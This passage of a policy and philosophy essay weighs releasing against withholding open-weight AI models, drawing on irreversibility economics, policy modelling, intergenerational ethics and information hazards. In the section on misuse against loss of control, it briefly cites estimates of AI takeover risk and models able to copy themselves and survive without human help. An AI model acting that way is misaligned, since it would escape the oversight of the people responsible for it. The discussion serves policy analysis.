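Many defenders would gain little from open weights anyway. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of national access to AI, identifies the organisations most at risk as poorly funded ones with old systems, which face stronger attackers but can't absorb AI defences. The attacks seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. An organisation that hasn't fixed these is unlikely to run a model with trillions of weights.

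Lost research is easier to recover. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, so if a model is closed, only people the developer admits can do it. But scientists who cannot run an experiment this year can usually run it next year. The loss becomes permanent if they needed the result by a certain date, for example before companies built a more powerful system with the same flaw. Tse and colleagues think that giving vetted researchers access preserves many of the benefits of openness, though it does not help talented outsiders whom nobody thinks to vet.

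### Power that settles with the few

The US order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide, showed how much power the holder of a closed model has and who can take control of it. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses lost access in the middle of tasks. International customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order, so this loss was disruptive but reversible. Other governments also learned that they could lose access again. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

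Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system. They were able to end their dependence on GPS, but it took a long time and tens of billions of dollars.

Repeating this with frontier AI would be harder. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and say two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Poorer countries can't train frontier models, so he considers open weights one of the few ways they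 can have AI that they control. If governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and unaudited providers.

Falling prices may eventually reduce this dependence. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. But he points out that a country with cheap access to someone else's service still depends on it, and that the computers needed for training continue to concentrate in a few places.

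AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone needs AI to do their job and must rent it from a few companies. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when there is reasonably confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It concedes that it may be impossible to withdraw an open model if its dangers are discovered after release, but considers many of the feared risks speculative.

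The best reply is that evidence of this quality often comes only after a release, when a restriction can no longer remove the model. In August 2025 AI Frontiers could write that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. Eight months later Anthropic announced a model that built working attacks on software by itself. Demanding proof before any restriction therefore means giving up the chance to learn about a model's risks before its release. AI Frontiers partly accepts this, since it would let governments require outside testing before a release, and such testing takes time.

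Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, writes about people endangered by their own government. He works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted chatbot leaves a record that the company can read, a spy can steal or a government can demand. If she runs a model on her own laptop, no one else holds that record, and she can download the model without a credit card. If the police get her plans, she may spend years in prison or be killed, so withholding open-weight models can also cause irreversible harm.

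However, she needs a private model that is good enough, not necessarily the newest one. A company that keeps its latest model closed doesn't take away the ones she can already download. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the assistants activists need. The largest open models don't solve this, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 data-centre chips for running Kimi K3. Gladstein's argument is therefore strong against a blanket ban on open weights but much weaker against delaying one frontier release. Authoritarian governments can also download open models, and unlike most dissidents they can afford the hardware for the largest.

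Whether concentrated power is irreversible depends on what its holders can do with it. Voters, courts and competitors have often broken up ordinary market power, slowly and at some expense. They could fail if the holders used AI to weaken them or to stay too far ahead for anyone to catch up. One company that withholds a model while several rivals sell similar ones adds little to this danger, but the danger would be much more serious if every leading company withheld its models for many years.

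### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), the economist Robert Pindyck studies choices in which both action and inaction have permanent effects. One example is a government deciding whether to make power stations cut their emissions. If it does, the stations' owners buy equipment they can't resell, so the money is gone even if the pollution turns out to be harmless. If it doesn't, pollution builds up and some of the damage lasts. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits ignores that the spending can't be recovered, which makes the policy look too attractive, and that some of the damage is permanent, which makes it look too unattractive.

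Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a numerical example. A policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average, so by an ordinary analysis the government should adopt it now. But in ten years the government will learn whether the pollution is 50% less or 50% more harmful than expected, and it would then adopt the policy only if the pollution is more harmful. Acting now gives up the $1.330 billion it could expect to save by waiting and avoids $1.243 billion of damage, so waiting is better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now avoids $1.492 billion of damage and is better by $162 million.

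"Waiting" here means letting the pollution continue, whereas a developer that waits keeps its model closed. The developer that withholds is therefore in the position of the government that acts early:

| Pindyck's model | A model's weights |
|---|---|
| Emissions continue | The developer publishes, and copies spread |
| The government adopts the policy | The developer withholds |
| Unrecoverable cost of the policy | Deaths, missed research and entrenched power that a later release can't make good |
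| Lasting damage that the policy avoids | Harm from copies that nobody can recall |
| Speed at which the pollutant disappears | Speed at which better defences make the copies harmless |
| Share of the cost recovered if the government drops the policy | Share of the benefit people still get if the developer publishes later |

In the last row, the one-way rule no longer holds, and Pindyck's government can drop the policy after ten years and recover some of its money. If it can recover 90%, acting now is better than waiting by $98 million. In his example, acting now and waiting are equally good at about 75%. Below 62.5%, the power to reverse is worth nothing, because the government would keep the policy even after learning that the pollution was fairly harmless.

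The percentages are specific to his example, but the reasoning also applies to AI. A developer's option to publish later is a strong argument for withholding a model now if a later release would recover most of what people lost through the delay. That is plausible for a few months of safety tests but much less so for five years, because by then the model will be obsolete and the people who would have used it will have built their work around someone else's service.

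Greater uncertainty doesn't always favour restraint either. When Pindyck widens the range of possible harm without changing the average, so that the pollution may turn out to be harmless, the government gains more by waiting before it spends the $2 billion. He calls this a "good news principle" because the value of waiting depends on how much the government would regret the expense if the news were good. Similarly, a developer that knows very little about its model has more to learn by withholding it, but may also be imposing a permanent loss to prevent a harm that would never have happened.

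Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, dispute the conclusion, which they attribute to Pindyck and others, that ignoring irreversibility leads to too much environmental protection. In their model, emissions can't fall below zero, so society can stop polluting but can't take the pollution back, much as a developer can't recall copies of a model. The result depends on the cost of environmental policy. If the policy is cheap, society can pollute more now because it can easily adopt the policy later. If it is expensive, society should pollute less than it would if nothing were irreversible, and their calibrated numbers give this second result. By analogy, people who could cheaply limit the harm from open models later have less reason to hold back now than people who could not.

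### The worked example with losses on both sides

In the earlier example, releasing the model at once was worth 20 on average. Waiting a year to learn whether it was harmful, then releasing it only if it was safe, was worth 40. The example assumed that a harmful model would never spread if the developer kept it closed, and that the only loss from waiting was the first year's benefit.

Suppose instead that if the model is harmful, somebody else releases an equivalent anyway with probability *r*. The model has a 20% chance of being harmful and would do damage of 150, so this lowers the expected value of waiting by 0.2 × 150 × *r*, or 30*r*. Suppose also that waiting causes a further permanent loss *W*. Waiting is then worth 40 − 30*r* − *W*, and it is better than releasing now only if 30*r* + *W* is below 20.

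| Chance that others release a harmful equivalent | Waiting is better if *W* is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 2/3 or more | Never |

At *r* = 0.5, a permanent loss of 5, half the first year's benefit, is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. Once *r* reaches two-thirds, waiting has no advantage even if it causes no permanent loss.

*W* must not include deaths that the model would have prevented during the first year, because the early benefit of 10 already covers them. Someone who thinks 10 undervalues those lives should raise that number instead. *W* covers losses that continue after a later release, such as a research result that came too late to be useful or a dependence on one supplier that users can't easily end.

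The result also changes if people use the year well. If defenders reduce the possible damage from 150 to 100 before others release the harmful model, the loss from that release falls from 30*r* to 20*r*. At *r* = 0.5, waiting is then better for any *W* below 10. The formula slightly understates the value of waiting in one respect, because a rival might also publish an equivalent of a safe model during the year and give people some of the early benefit. It overstates that value in another, because in it the developer still learns for certain whether its own model is harmful.

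### Commey's four policies

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* goes beyond a choice between releasing and waiting, and asks whom a delay affects. It compares four policies:

- controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model or chooses who may use it;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before everyone else;
- safeguarded open weights, released at once with built-in refusals that skilled users can remove;
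- minimally restricted open weights, released at once with few such safeguards.

Three groups use the capability. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal a model, distil it or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread over many organisations, often with little money. As in the earlier calculation about open substitutes, Commey assumes that substitutes turn up at a constant average rate, but gives each group its own rate. Under controlled access, the baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

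With those rates, controlled access gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders. Commey proves that this happens exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. A public release then helps defenders more, if the capability is equally useful to both. After one year without a release, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, so a release raises the proportion of each group with the capability by that many percentage points. But if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence, release can still help the adversaries more. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, because almost none of them would have found a substitute by themselves.

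In a simplified version of the model, there may be a tipping point in how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access is better below it, and open release is better above it. The tipping point is usually at a lower speed when many independent defenders can each do useful work. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, there is no tipping point, and control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

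A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they install their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With the baseline rates, including 2.5 a year for μ, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (0.5) and adversaries fast (4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and lengthening the window hardly helps.

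To compare the policies, Commey adds up each one's benefits over time, subtracts the harms, and then subtracts a separate one-off penalty for lasting losses that nobody can undo. This penalty is 0.38 for safeguarded weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones. The baseline sets it to zero for controlled access, although Commey acknowledges that closed systems can also cause lasting losses, for example if a thief breaks into the provider or a government captures it.

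| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Share of 2,048 cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them. Commey doesn't recommend a window of 1.72 years, which is close to the model's two-year maximum. The shares in the right-hand column come from 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and are not probabilities that a policy is right. They also depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

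The baseline builds in the one-way rule by setting the irreversible cost of controlled access to zero. When Commey varies this cost from 0 to 0.65, controlled access is best in 25.8% of cases in the lowest quarter of that range and 12.7% in the highest quarter. The cost also applies to the defender-first window, because the model stays closed while the window lasts. In Commey's formula, a cost of about 0.1 is enough to make the 1.72-year window worse than releasing safeguarded weights immediately, though a shorter window might still be slightly better. If closed and open systems had equal irreversible costs, immediate release would be better than the 1.72-year window however large those costs were.

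Another assumption works against controlled access. Commey gives safeguarded weights a benefit of 0.34 a year, for things like privacy, competition and local control, and gives controlled access only 0.08. Over time, the difference adds up to about 0.74, more than twice the margin by which safeguarded weights beat controlled access in the baseline. Someone who thinks a good hosted service provides most of those benefits could therefore reverse that ranking without changing any assumptions about attackers or permanence.

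The model is more useful for showing what a developer would have to find out. For instance, if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding doesn't deprive that state of anything and may leave defenders worse off. Withholding is then justified only by the other misuse and lasting harm it prevents, which may still be large if many opportunistic attackers have no substitute.

### Misuse deaths against loss of control

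The choice between releasing and withholding a model is hardest when either could lead to catastrophe. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He still thinks releasing them would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could freely study and retrain them and the public would learn sooner what AI can do, which would reduce the risk of people losing control of much more powerful AI later.

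His conclusion depends on how large he thinks the later risk is. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 80,000 chance of everyone dying equals 100,000 expected deaths. A year of such releases would only have to lower the risk of extinction by slightly more than that chance to prevent more deaths than it caused. Nobody can measure so small an effect, and a release could just as easily raise the risk by that much.

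The death estimate is also uncertain. Greenblatt says that open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%, and that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people. A 0.1% yearly chance of 30 million deaths averages 30,000 deaths a year, so his figure requires either a chance about three times as high or the possibility of much worse pandemics. He does stress that a few extreme events could account for much of the total, and that one widely reported attack might inspire others.

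He doesn't campaign for such releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. His view would change if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, since open weights would then add less. He would oppose releasing models that could substantially speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help experts develop new biological weapons.

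One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models and withhold large ones, and most of the research would still happen. Small models also become dangerous later than large ones, and a company loses fewer customers by removing hazardous biology from their training data. Greenblatt answered that researchers would probably use larger models as their tools improved, but agreed that further releases might not matter. Another reader pointed out that a country such as North Korea, which probably can't build a frontier model, might retrain one that somebody else had published. Releasing weights could then increase the risks that Greenblatt hopes to reduce, and a release, unlike a decision to withhold, can't be reversed once this becomes clear.

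## Whether later generations are owed special caution

The argument for waiting would hold even if the developer were the only person affected. Someone who lives alone does better to check whether something would poison her only well before she does it. But most people affected by a release have no part in the decision, and many are children or not yet born. The question is whether this justifies more caution than the size of the gains and losses alone would.

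### The argument in steps

The case for special caution can be set out like this:

1. Successors who are not yet born can't consent to a release, object to it or bargain over its terms, and the people who decide will not be there to compensate them.
2. Successors may value things differently from the people who decide.
3. If a release can be undone, successors can correct a decision they dislike. If it can't, they lose that remedy too.
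4. Anyone who chooses for people in this position owes them more caution than her own interest would require.
5. Developers and governments therefore owe successors more caution about irreversible releases than their own interest would require.

The first premise is strictly true only of people born long after the decision, since today's children will be able to vote. Living people can also speak for the unborn. Brown Weiss's *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"* describes a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court of the Philippines let 42 children sue on behalf of future generations to stop the leasing of rainforest. An executive order later cancelled 65 of the leases. This worked because a government can cancel a lease while the trees are still standing. Someone who sues for the unborn a month after a developer publishes a model might win money for better defences,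 but can't get the model back.

The second premise is the reason *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (Brown Weiss, 2008) gives for leaving successors a range of options. Nobody can predict their values, so they need the means to satisfy whatever values they have. But releasing a model also changes what successors want. Children who grow up with a capable model on every phone may be content with it. Meijers imagines a generation that uses up the planet's resources and teaches its children to want little, so the children are as satisfied as their parents were. If satisfaction were all that counted, the parents would have done nothing unjust, which is hard to believe. Successors' later approval, whether of a release or of a world without the model, is therefore weak evidence that they got a fair choice.

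The third premise explains why irreversibility matters. Gaba, in *Environmental Ethics and Our Moral Relationship to Future Generations*, gives the example of building on a coast. If later people can remove the buildings and restore the shore fairly quickly, they can act on their own values as freely as people can today. He thinks future generations raise a distinct moral question only when an effect is irreversible and reaches people more than two or three generations (roughly 80 to 100 years) from now. Effects felt sooner raise the same concerns as a dispute among the living, who know their grandchildren's preferences and can speak for them. A widely known method of making a weapon might meet this test, but few model files would, because most are obsolete within years.

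The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a developer must count successors' losses as fully as its own. This is already demanding for a company that bears only part of the loss, since in the earlier example it would release its model only if the early benefit exceeded 30. On the strong reading, even a threshold of 30 is too low, because the people at risk can't speak for themselves.

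Lack of consent doesn't establish the strong reading. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient's sight but leaves a scar on her face. The surgeon deserves no blame, even though he couldn't ask her first. Because she can't consent, he must act in her interest, but he need not be more reluctant to operate than the benefits warrant.

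One reply is that the surgeon knows what nearly every patient would want, while successors' wishes are much harder to guess. Another comes from Palombella (2023), who argues in *Irreversible Choices and Future Generations' Rights* that people may dispose of their own present but not of other people's future. He compares this with the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, under which people are unfree if somebody else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. On this view, a good result would not fully excuse a developer who settled the matter for everyone. But Palombella has in mind threats such as nuclear devastation and global warming. He also concedes that his principle risks being redundant, since every generation can dispose of whatever present it inherits.

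### Options, quality and access

Brown Weiss's three principles are a more detailed account of what people might owe their successors. In *The Planetary Trust* (1984), she argues that each generation holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust, as both trustee and beneficiary. To work out the terms of the trust, she borrows a method from the philosopher John Rawls and asks what a generation would want if it didn't know when in history it would live. It would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation did. She derives three duties from this:

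- conservation of options: each generation keeps the resource base diverse enough for later people to solve their own problems and satisfy their own values;
- conservation of quality: it passes on the planet in no worse condition, on balance, than it received it;
- conservation of access: it gives its members equitable access to what earlier generations left, and preserves that access for later ones.

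In *Intergenerational Fairness and Water Resources*, Brown Weiss (1993) explains the difference between options and quality with a trust fund, whose investments may be sound but too similar, or varied but poor. She also wants the principles to be fair to the living, and says in *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations* that they should not require present people to sacrifice greatly for later ones.

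She was writing about things like rivers and the climate, so applying her principles to AI takes some inference. *Environmental Slow AI* applies them to how much computing and storage AI uses, which is a separate issue from whether to publish a model.

Releasing a model both removes options and adds them. Suppose a developer publishes a model that designs proteins. Nobody can then choose a world without that ability, but a student in 2060 may be able to do things her grandparents couldn't. Brown Weiss accepts that people can fulfil the options principle by developing new technologies, such as substitutes for a scarce resource.

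Releasing a model might give later generations thousands of new uses and remove a single choice, but counting these options doesn't settle whether later generations are owed special caution, because the options belong to different parties. Individuals gain the uses, while the lost choice belonged to society as a whole, or at least to a government able to overrule the model's owner.

Brown Weiss's wording helps a little here, because she asks each generation not to restrict later options "unduly" and wants only the kinds of diversity that make the whole system robust. By that standard, it hardly matters if later generations can't choose a world without a certain translation model, but it would matter a great deal if they could no longer stop individuals from starting epidemics, because they could then lose many of their other options as well.

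The other two principles are easier to apply, though they can conflict. A release that leads to more fraud and better medical care could satisfy the quality principle if the medical benefit outweighs the harm from fraud. The access principle favours openness, since the owner of a closed model can turn people away or charge more than they can pay. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes a right of access to AI, which would oblige governments to provide equitable access now and to protect the environment and infrastructure that later generations will need for their own access. But a well-run public service might satisfy that right without releasing the weights.

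### The non-identity problem

Parfit compares two catastrophes. In the first, a lazy technician doesn't check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked it, so he made them worse off. In the second, a community chooses a risky energy policy, which raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a similar disaster. This policy changes whom people marry and when they have children. A child conceived a month later grows from different cells and is a different person. After two centuries, probably nobody alive would also have been born under the safe policy. If the victims' lives are worth living, the risky policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

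Small events can change who is later born. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. A widely used AI model would surely do as much. Suppose somebody in 2226 builds a weapon with a method that a developer published in 2026. The victims could not truthfully say the developer had made them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

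In *Do we owe a Duty to Future Generations to Preserve the Global Environment?*, the lawyer Anthony D'Amato (1990) used this argument against Brown Weiss. He argued that a policy cannot be morally justified solely by its benefit to future people, because it replaces those people with others. She answered that generations hold their rights as groups, whoever their members turn out to be. He asked whether a group is still the same group once every member has been replaced.

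The problem doesn't arise for people already alive when the developer decides, and they may well be the main heirs of any given model file. It concerns methods and abilities that last for generations. It also applies to withholding a model, since nobody in 2226 could complain that a developer in 2026 had made them worse off by doing so.

### Which replies protect options

Parfit argues that an act can be wrong even if it has no victim. He imagines two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. The first treats pregnant women, so that each year 1,000 children are born without a disability they would otherwise have had. The second advises women to delay conception, so that 1,000 children without the disability are born instead of 1,000 different children with it. Parfit considers the programmes equally worthwhile. He concludes that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than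 those who might have lived, even if this is worse for nobody.

This impersonal principle protects later generations' options only indirectly. If they have fewer choices but live just as well, it gives no reason to object to a release, and if the release improves their lives, it gives a reason to support it. Objecting to the loss of choice itself requires the further assumption that a wide range of choice is good in itself. Parfit also limited the principle to cases in which the same number of people will live either way, and a technology that changes how whole societies work is unlikely to leave that number unchanged. Parfit's *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017) offers a broader principle, under which a choice that lowers well-being can be wrong even if it is worse for no one.

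Another reply changes the definition of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a threshold view, on which an act can harm a person by bringing her into existence below some minimum standard, even though she would not otherwise have existed. If that minimum includes an adequate range of choices, the view supports a duty to preserve options for later generations. The minimum probably should include this, but the duty would be narrow, because someone can have plenty of choices in a society that cannot withdraw a particular AI model. The threshold view would count mainly against releases that could leave people destitute or destroy their institutions of self-government. Rawls held a similar view about savings. According to Meijers, he thought each generation must pass on enough to establish or maintain just institutions, but has no duty to save more once these are secure.

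The most direct support for a duty about later generations' options is the idea that people can owe something to whoever will exist. Suppose a landlord blocks a fire exit and lowers the rent, which attracts a tenant who could not otherwise have afforded the flat. The landlord still owed a clear exit to whoever moved in. Brown Weiss views future generations roughly this way, as a class whose members acquire individual rights once they are alive. Palombella adds that a right protects a specific interest, so someone can violate it without making the right-holder's life worse overall.

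That interest could be in having a range of choices, so this reply can support a duty about options, and it largely answers D'Amato's question about groups. However, it doesn't show which choices later generations have a right to. Housing law settles this for fire exits, but no comparable rule entitles people in 2100 to decide who has a certain AI model.

Duties to later generations can also rest on duties to people who are already alive. Meijers describes an argument by the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Axel Gosseries that today's adults have duties to today's children, who will one day have duties to their own children. Adults would wrong their children by leaving them unable to fulfil those duties. This supports a duty to preserve options quite well, because parents who can't withdraw a dangerous capability have one less way to protect their children. It also avoids most of the non-identity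 problem, since today's children already exist. Barresi (1998), in *Advocacy, Frame, and the Intergenerational Imperative*, also wants to rely on rights and duties among living people within each country. He thinks people care most about their own descendants and least about those of strangers. That may make such duties easier to enforce at home, but it offers less to people elsewhere.

None of these replies has ended the debate. Davidson (2008), in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations*, thinks the lack of a satisfactory solution itself justifies a precautionary approach to climate damage. That is a good reason not to dismiss future victims because of a philosophical puzzle, but it doesn't show that their interests deserve more weight than anyone else's.

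### The sceptical reply

A sceptic can agree that successors matter as much as living people and still deny that they call for any special caution. The sceptic can argue that an ordinary estimate of gains and losses already accounts for permanence, which makes the expected loss larger because the damage lasts longer, and for ignorance of successors' values, which makes the estimate less certain. Nor is the inability to consent unique to successors, since infants and unconscious patients can't consent either. On this view, the apparent special duty comes only from very large stakes over a very long time, and giving successors extra weight would count the same facts twice.

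The sceptic is right about permanence, but will find it harder to explain away the difference between taking a risk and imposing one. A woman may bet her own savings on a venture that is slightly more likely to succeed than to fail, but a trustee who did the same with a child's inheritance would be acting badly. The sceptic could answer that losing everything hurts more than doubling the money helps, or that trustees allowed to gamble will sometimes do so for their own benefit. Both answers also apply to AI developers, so a sceptic who accepts them may recommend nearly as much caution as someone who believes in a special duty.

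### If successors are richer and wiser

Another objection is that later people will be better able to look after themselves. Brown Weiss calls one version of this the "opulent consumption" model, in which people use resources freely now because this will make later generations wealthier. She rejects it because it ignores environmental costs and the need to keep resources usable. But she accepts that even climate change might not leave later people worse off if it is slow, people limit the direct damage, and successors receive the tools and resources to adapt. Similarly, richer successors could afford better vaccines and more secure software, and would then have less to fear from an old model.

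This argument is reasonable for the average person in 2100, but weaker for poor people, whom Brown Weiss expects to suffer most from climate change because they are least able to adapt. A large bank may survive a cyberattack that would close a district hospital in a poor country. The argument also barely applies to the first people who inherit a release, because next year's officials will be hardly any richer or wiser than this year's.

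Greater wealth would help successors cope with a bad decision, but if they are wiser, more is lost when somebody else decides for them, because they would have made a better decision themselves.

### When the two views recommend different actions

The earlier example shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose all the early benefit of a release goes to people alive now and all the loss falls on later generations. The sceptic counts the expected loss as 30. Someone who believes in a special duty gives later generations' losses extra weight. If that weight is, for illustration, one and a half times the normal one, they count the expected loss as 45.

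| Early benefit of release | Sceptic | Special duty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Wait | Wait |
| 40 | Release now | Wait |
| 60 | Release now | Release now |

The views differ only when the early benefit is between 30 and 45. If half the benefit also went to successors and received the same extra weight, the upper limit would fall to 36. If successors received all of it, the views would not differ.

A special duty to later generations therefore matters most when living people benefit and later people bear the harm, for instance if a company publishes a model to win customers quickly and the damage builds up over decades. It makes little difference for a model that could help start a pandemic, which both sides of the debate would withhold in most circumstances, or for a translation tool, which both would publish.

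The views can also differ over a release that hurts nobody. Suppose a model does only good, but later people would have liked to decide for themselves whether to have it. The sceptic sees no loss if those people's lives are no worse. Someone who believes later people have a right to options thinks they have lost something, though perhaps not enough to justify keeping a useful model from everyone else.

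### Withholding for good

If the special duty to later generations holds, it also applies to permanently withholding a technology. Unborn people can't consent to losing a technology any more than to its spread, and they might value it more than the people who suppressed it did. After a temporary delay, later generations can still publish the model, but if a government orders every copy deleted and bans the research for two generations, they may be unable even to rebuild it.

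Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to help, which would make releasing a harmful model worse than withholding a useful one. This principle applies equally between people alive at the same time, so it doesn't create a special duty to later generations. It also doesn't excuse a government that stops other people from developing something useful, because that is more than a failure to help.

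Özcan and colleagues conclude that a model must not be released at all if it can't be released safely. This fits a duty to preserve options if it means "not until it is safe", and if somebody keeps the weights and can reconsider the decision. A permanent ban is harder to defend, unless the danger is so great that almost any later society would want the model gone.

The duty will count against releases more often than against withholding, because withholding is permanent only if everyone who could build the model holds back. The main exception is a capability that nobody else is pursuing. If its only developer destroys the weights and records, later generations may never learn that they had a choice.

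## Open scientific knowledge as an inheritance

Unlike most of what one generation leaves to the next, knowledge doesn't shrink when people use or share it. If ten heirs share a field, each gets a tenth of the harvest, and oil that people burn this year is gone for everyone later. But a student who learns a proof leaves just as much of it for everybody else, and if she improves it, there is more to pass on.

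People therefore often offer knowledge as compensation for what they consume. A generation that burns most of the easily reached oil can point out that it also leaves behind solar panels and the science to improve them. Brown Weiss accepts such substitutes in principle as a way to conserve options. But knowing how to build a solar panel makes up for lost oil much better than any knowledge makes up for a lost species. Knowledge that one company keeps to itself also does not compensate anyone outside that company.

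Once a dangerous discovery is published, later generations can't refuse it or keep only the useful part. This makes it different from an ordinary inheritance, since in many countries an heir can refuse an estate that consists mostly of debts.

### The norm of open science

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists feel bound by. Scientists should judge a claim by the evidence and not by who makes it, put the work before private gain, and doubt everything until they have tested it. The fourth norm, which Merton called "communism", is common ownership of findings. Someone who discovers a law of nature can't own it or leave it to their children, but they get recognition and perhaps their name on it, as with Boyle's law.

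Secrecy breaks this norm even when the motive is innocent. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. People admired his talent and perhaps his modesty, but also thought he was selfish.

The norm suggests an argument that later researchers have a claim to what earlier ones found. Every scientist starts from results that others shared freely. Merton quotes Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, and describes scientific progress as a collaboration between past and present generations. A scientist who uses these shared results but keeps her own secret ignores the terms on which she received them.

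This is a reasonably strong argument from fairness, and it seems to cover AI companies, whose models learn from centuries of other people's writing. But Merton was describing what scientists believe, which doesn't prove them right. And a duty to share useful findings doesn't obviously extend to a finding that would injure the people who receive it. The law also didn't require scientists to follow the norm. Merton cites an 1897 American court decision that an inventor may withhold his knowledge from the public. Some scientists responded by patenting their own work to keep it available to everyone.

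### When true knowledge does harm

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. It can also be a general idea, because a capable developer who learns that something is possible may work out the details alone. Even discussing published facts can add to the danger, because pointing out the most effective of the many ways to do harm saves an adversary the work of finding them.

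Bostrom catalogues these hazards but doesn't estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. The concept therefore gives researchers a reason to check for hazards before publishing, but no rule for deciding what to publish.

A publication can be both a gift and a burden because the same facts can often be used to protect people or to harm them. According to an official statement reprinted by the US National Academies, research on what makes bird flu spread is critically important for preventing a pandemic, but some of the results could be misused. A health official trying to identify dangerous changes in a wild virus needs much the same information as someone trying to make a dangerous virus.

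### Whom a publication helps more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers benefit more if they would not have got the knowledge anyway and if they can understand and use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. Defenders need the same abilities, as well as a solution that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

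Some knowledge is lopsided. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a design for a machine that enriches uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Software flaws are at the other extreme, and computer scientists usually publish them after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix. Many AI researchers borrowed this custom, along with its assumption that openness favours defence. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the assumption holds for AI, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to repair than code. One of their examples is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Their questions give different answers in the two cases:

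| Question | A flaw in software | A method for imitating voices |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states would, but many criminals would not |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | The maker may not know about the flaw | Large technology companies might well |
| Is there a good fix? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | No simple one, since people recognise each other by voice |
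| Can the fix spread? | Yes, often through automatic updates | With difficulty, since detection may require monitoring calls |

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out accidents and all benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth. A paper could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

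The hacking models of 2026 fit this contrast less neatly. As with ordinary disclosure, software makers can patch the flaws that a model like Mythos Preview finds. But people can keep using a published model to find new flaws, including flaws in old software that nobody maintains.

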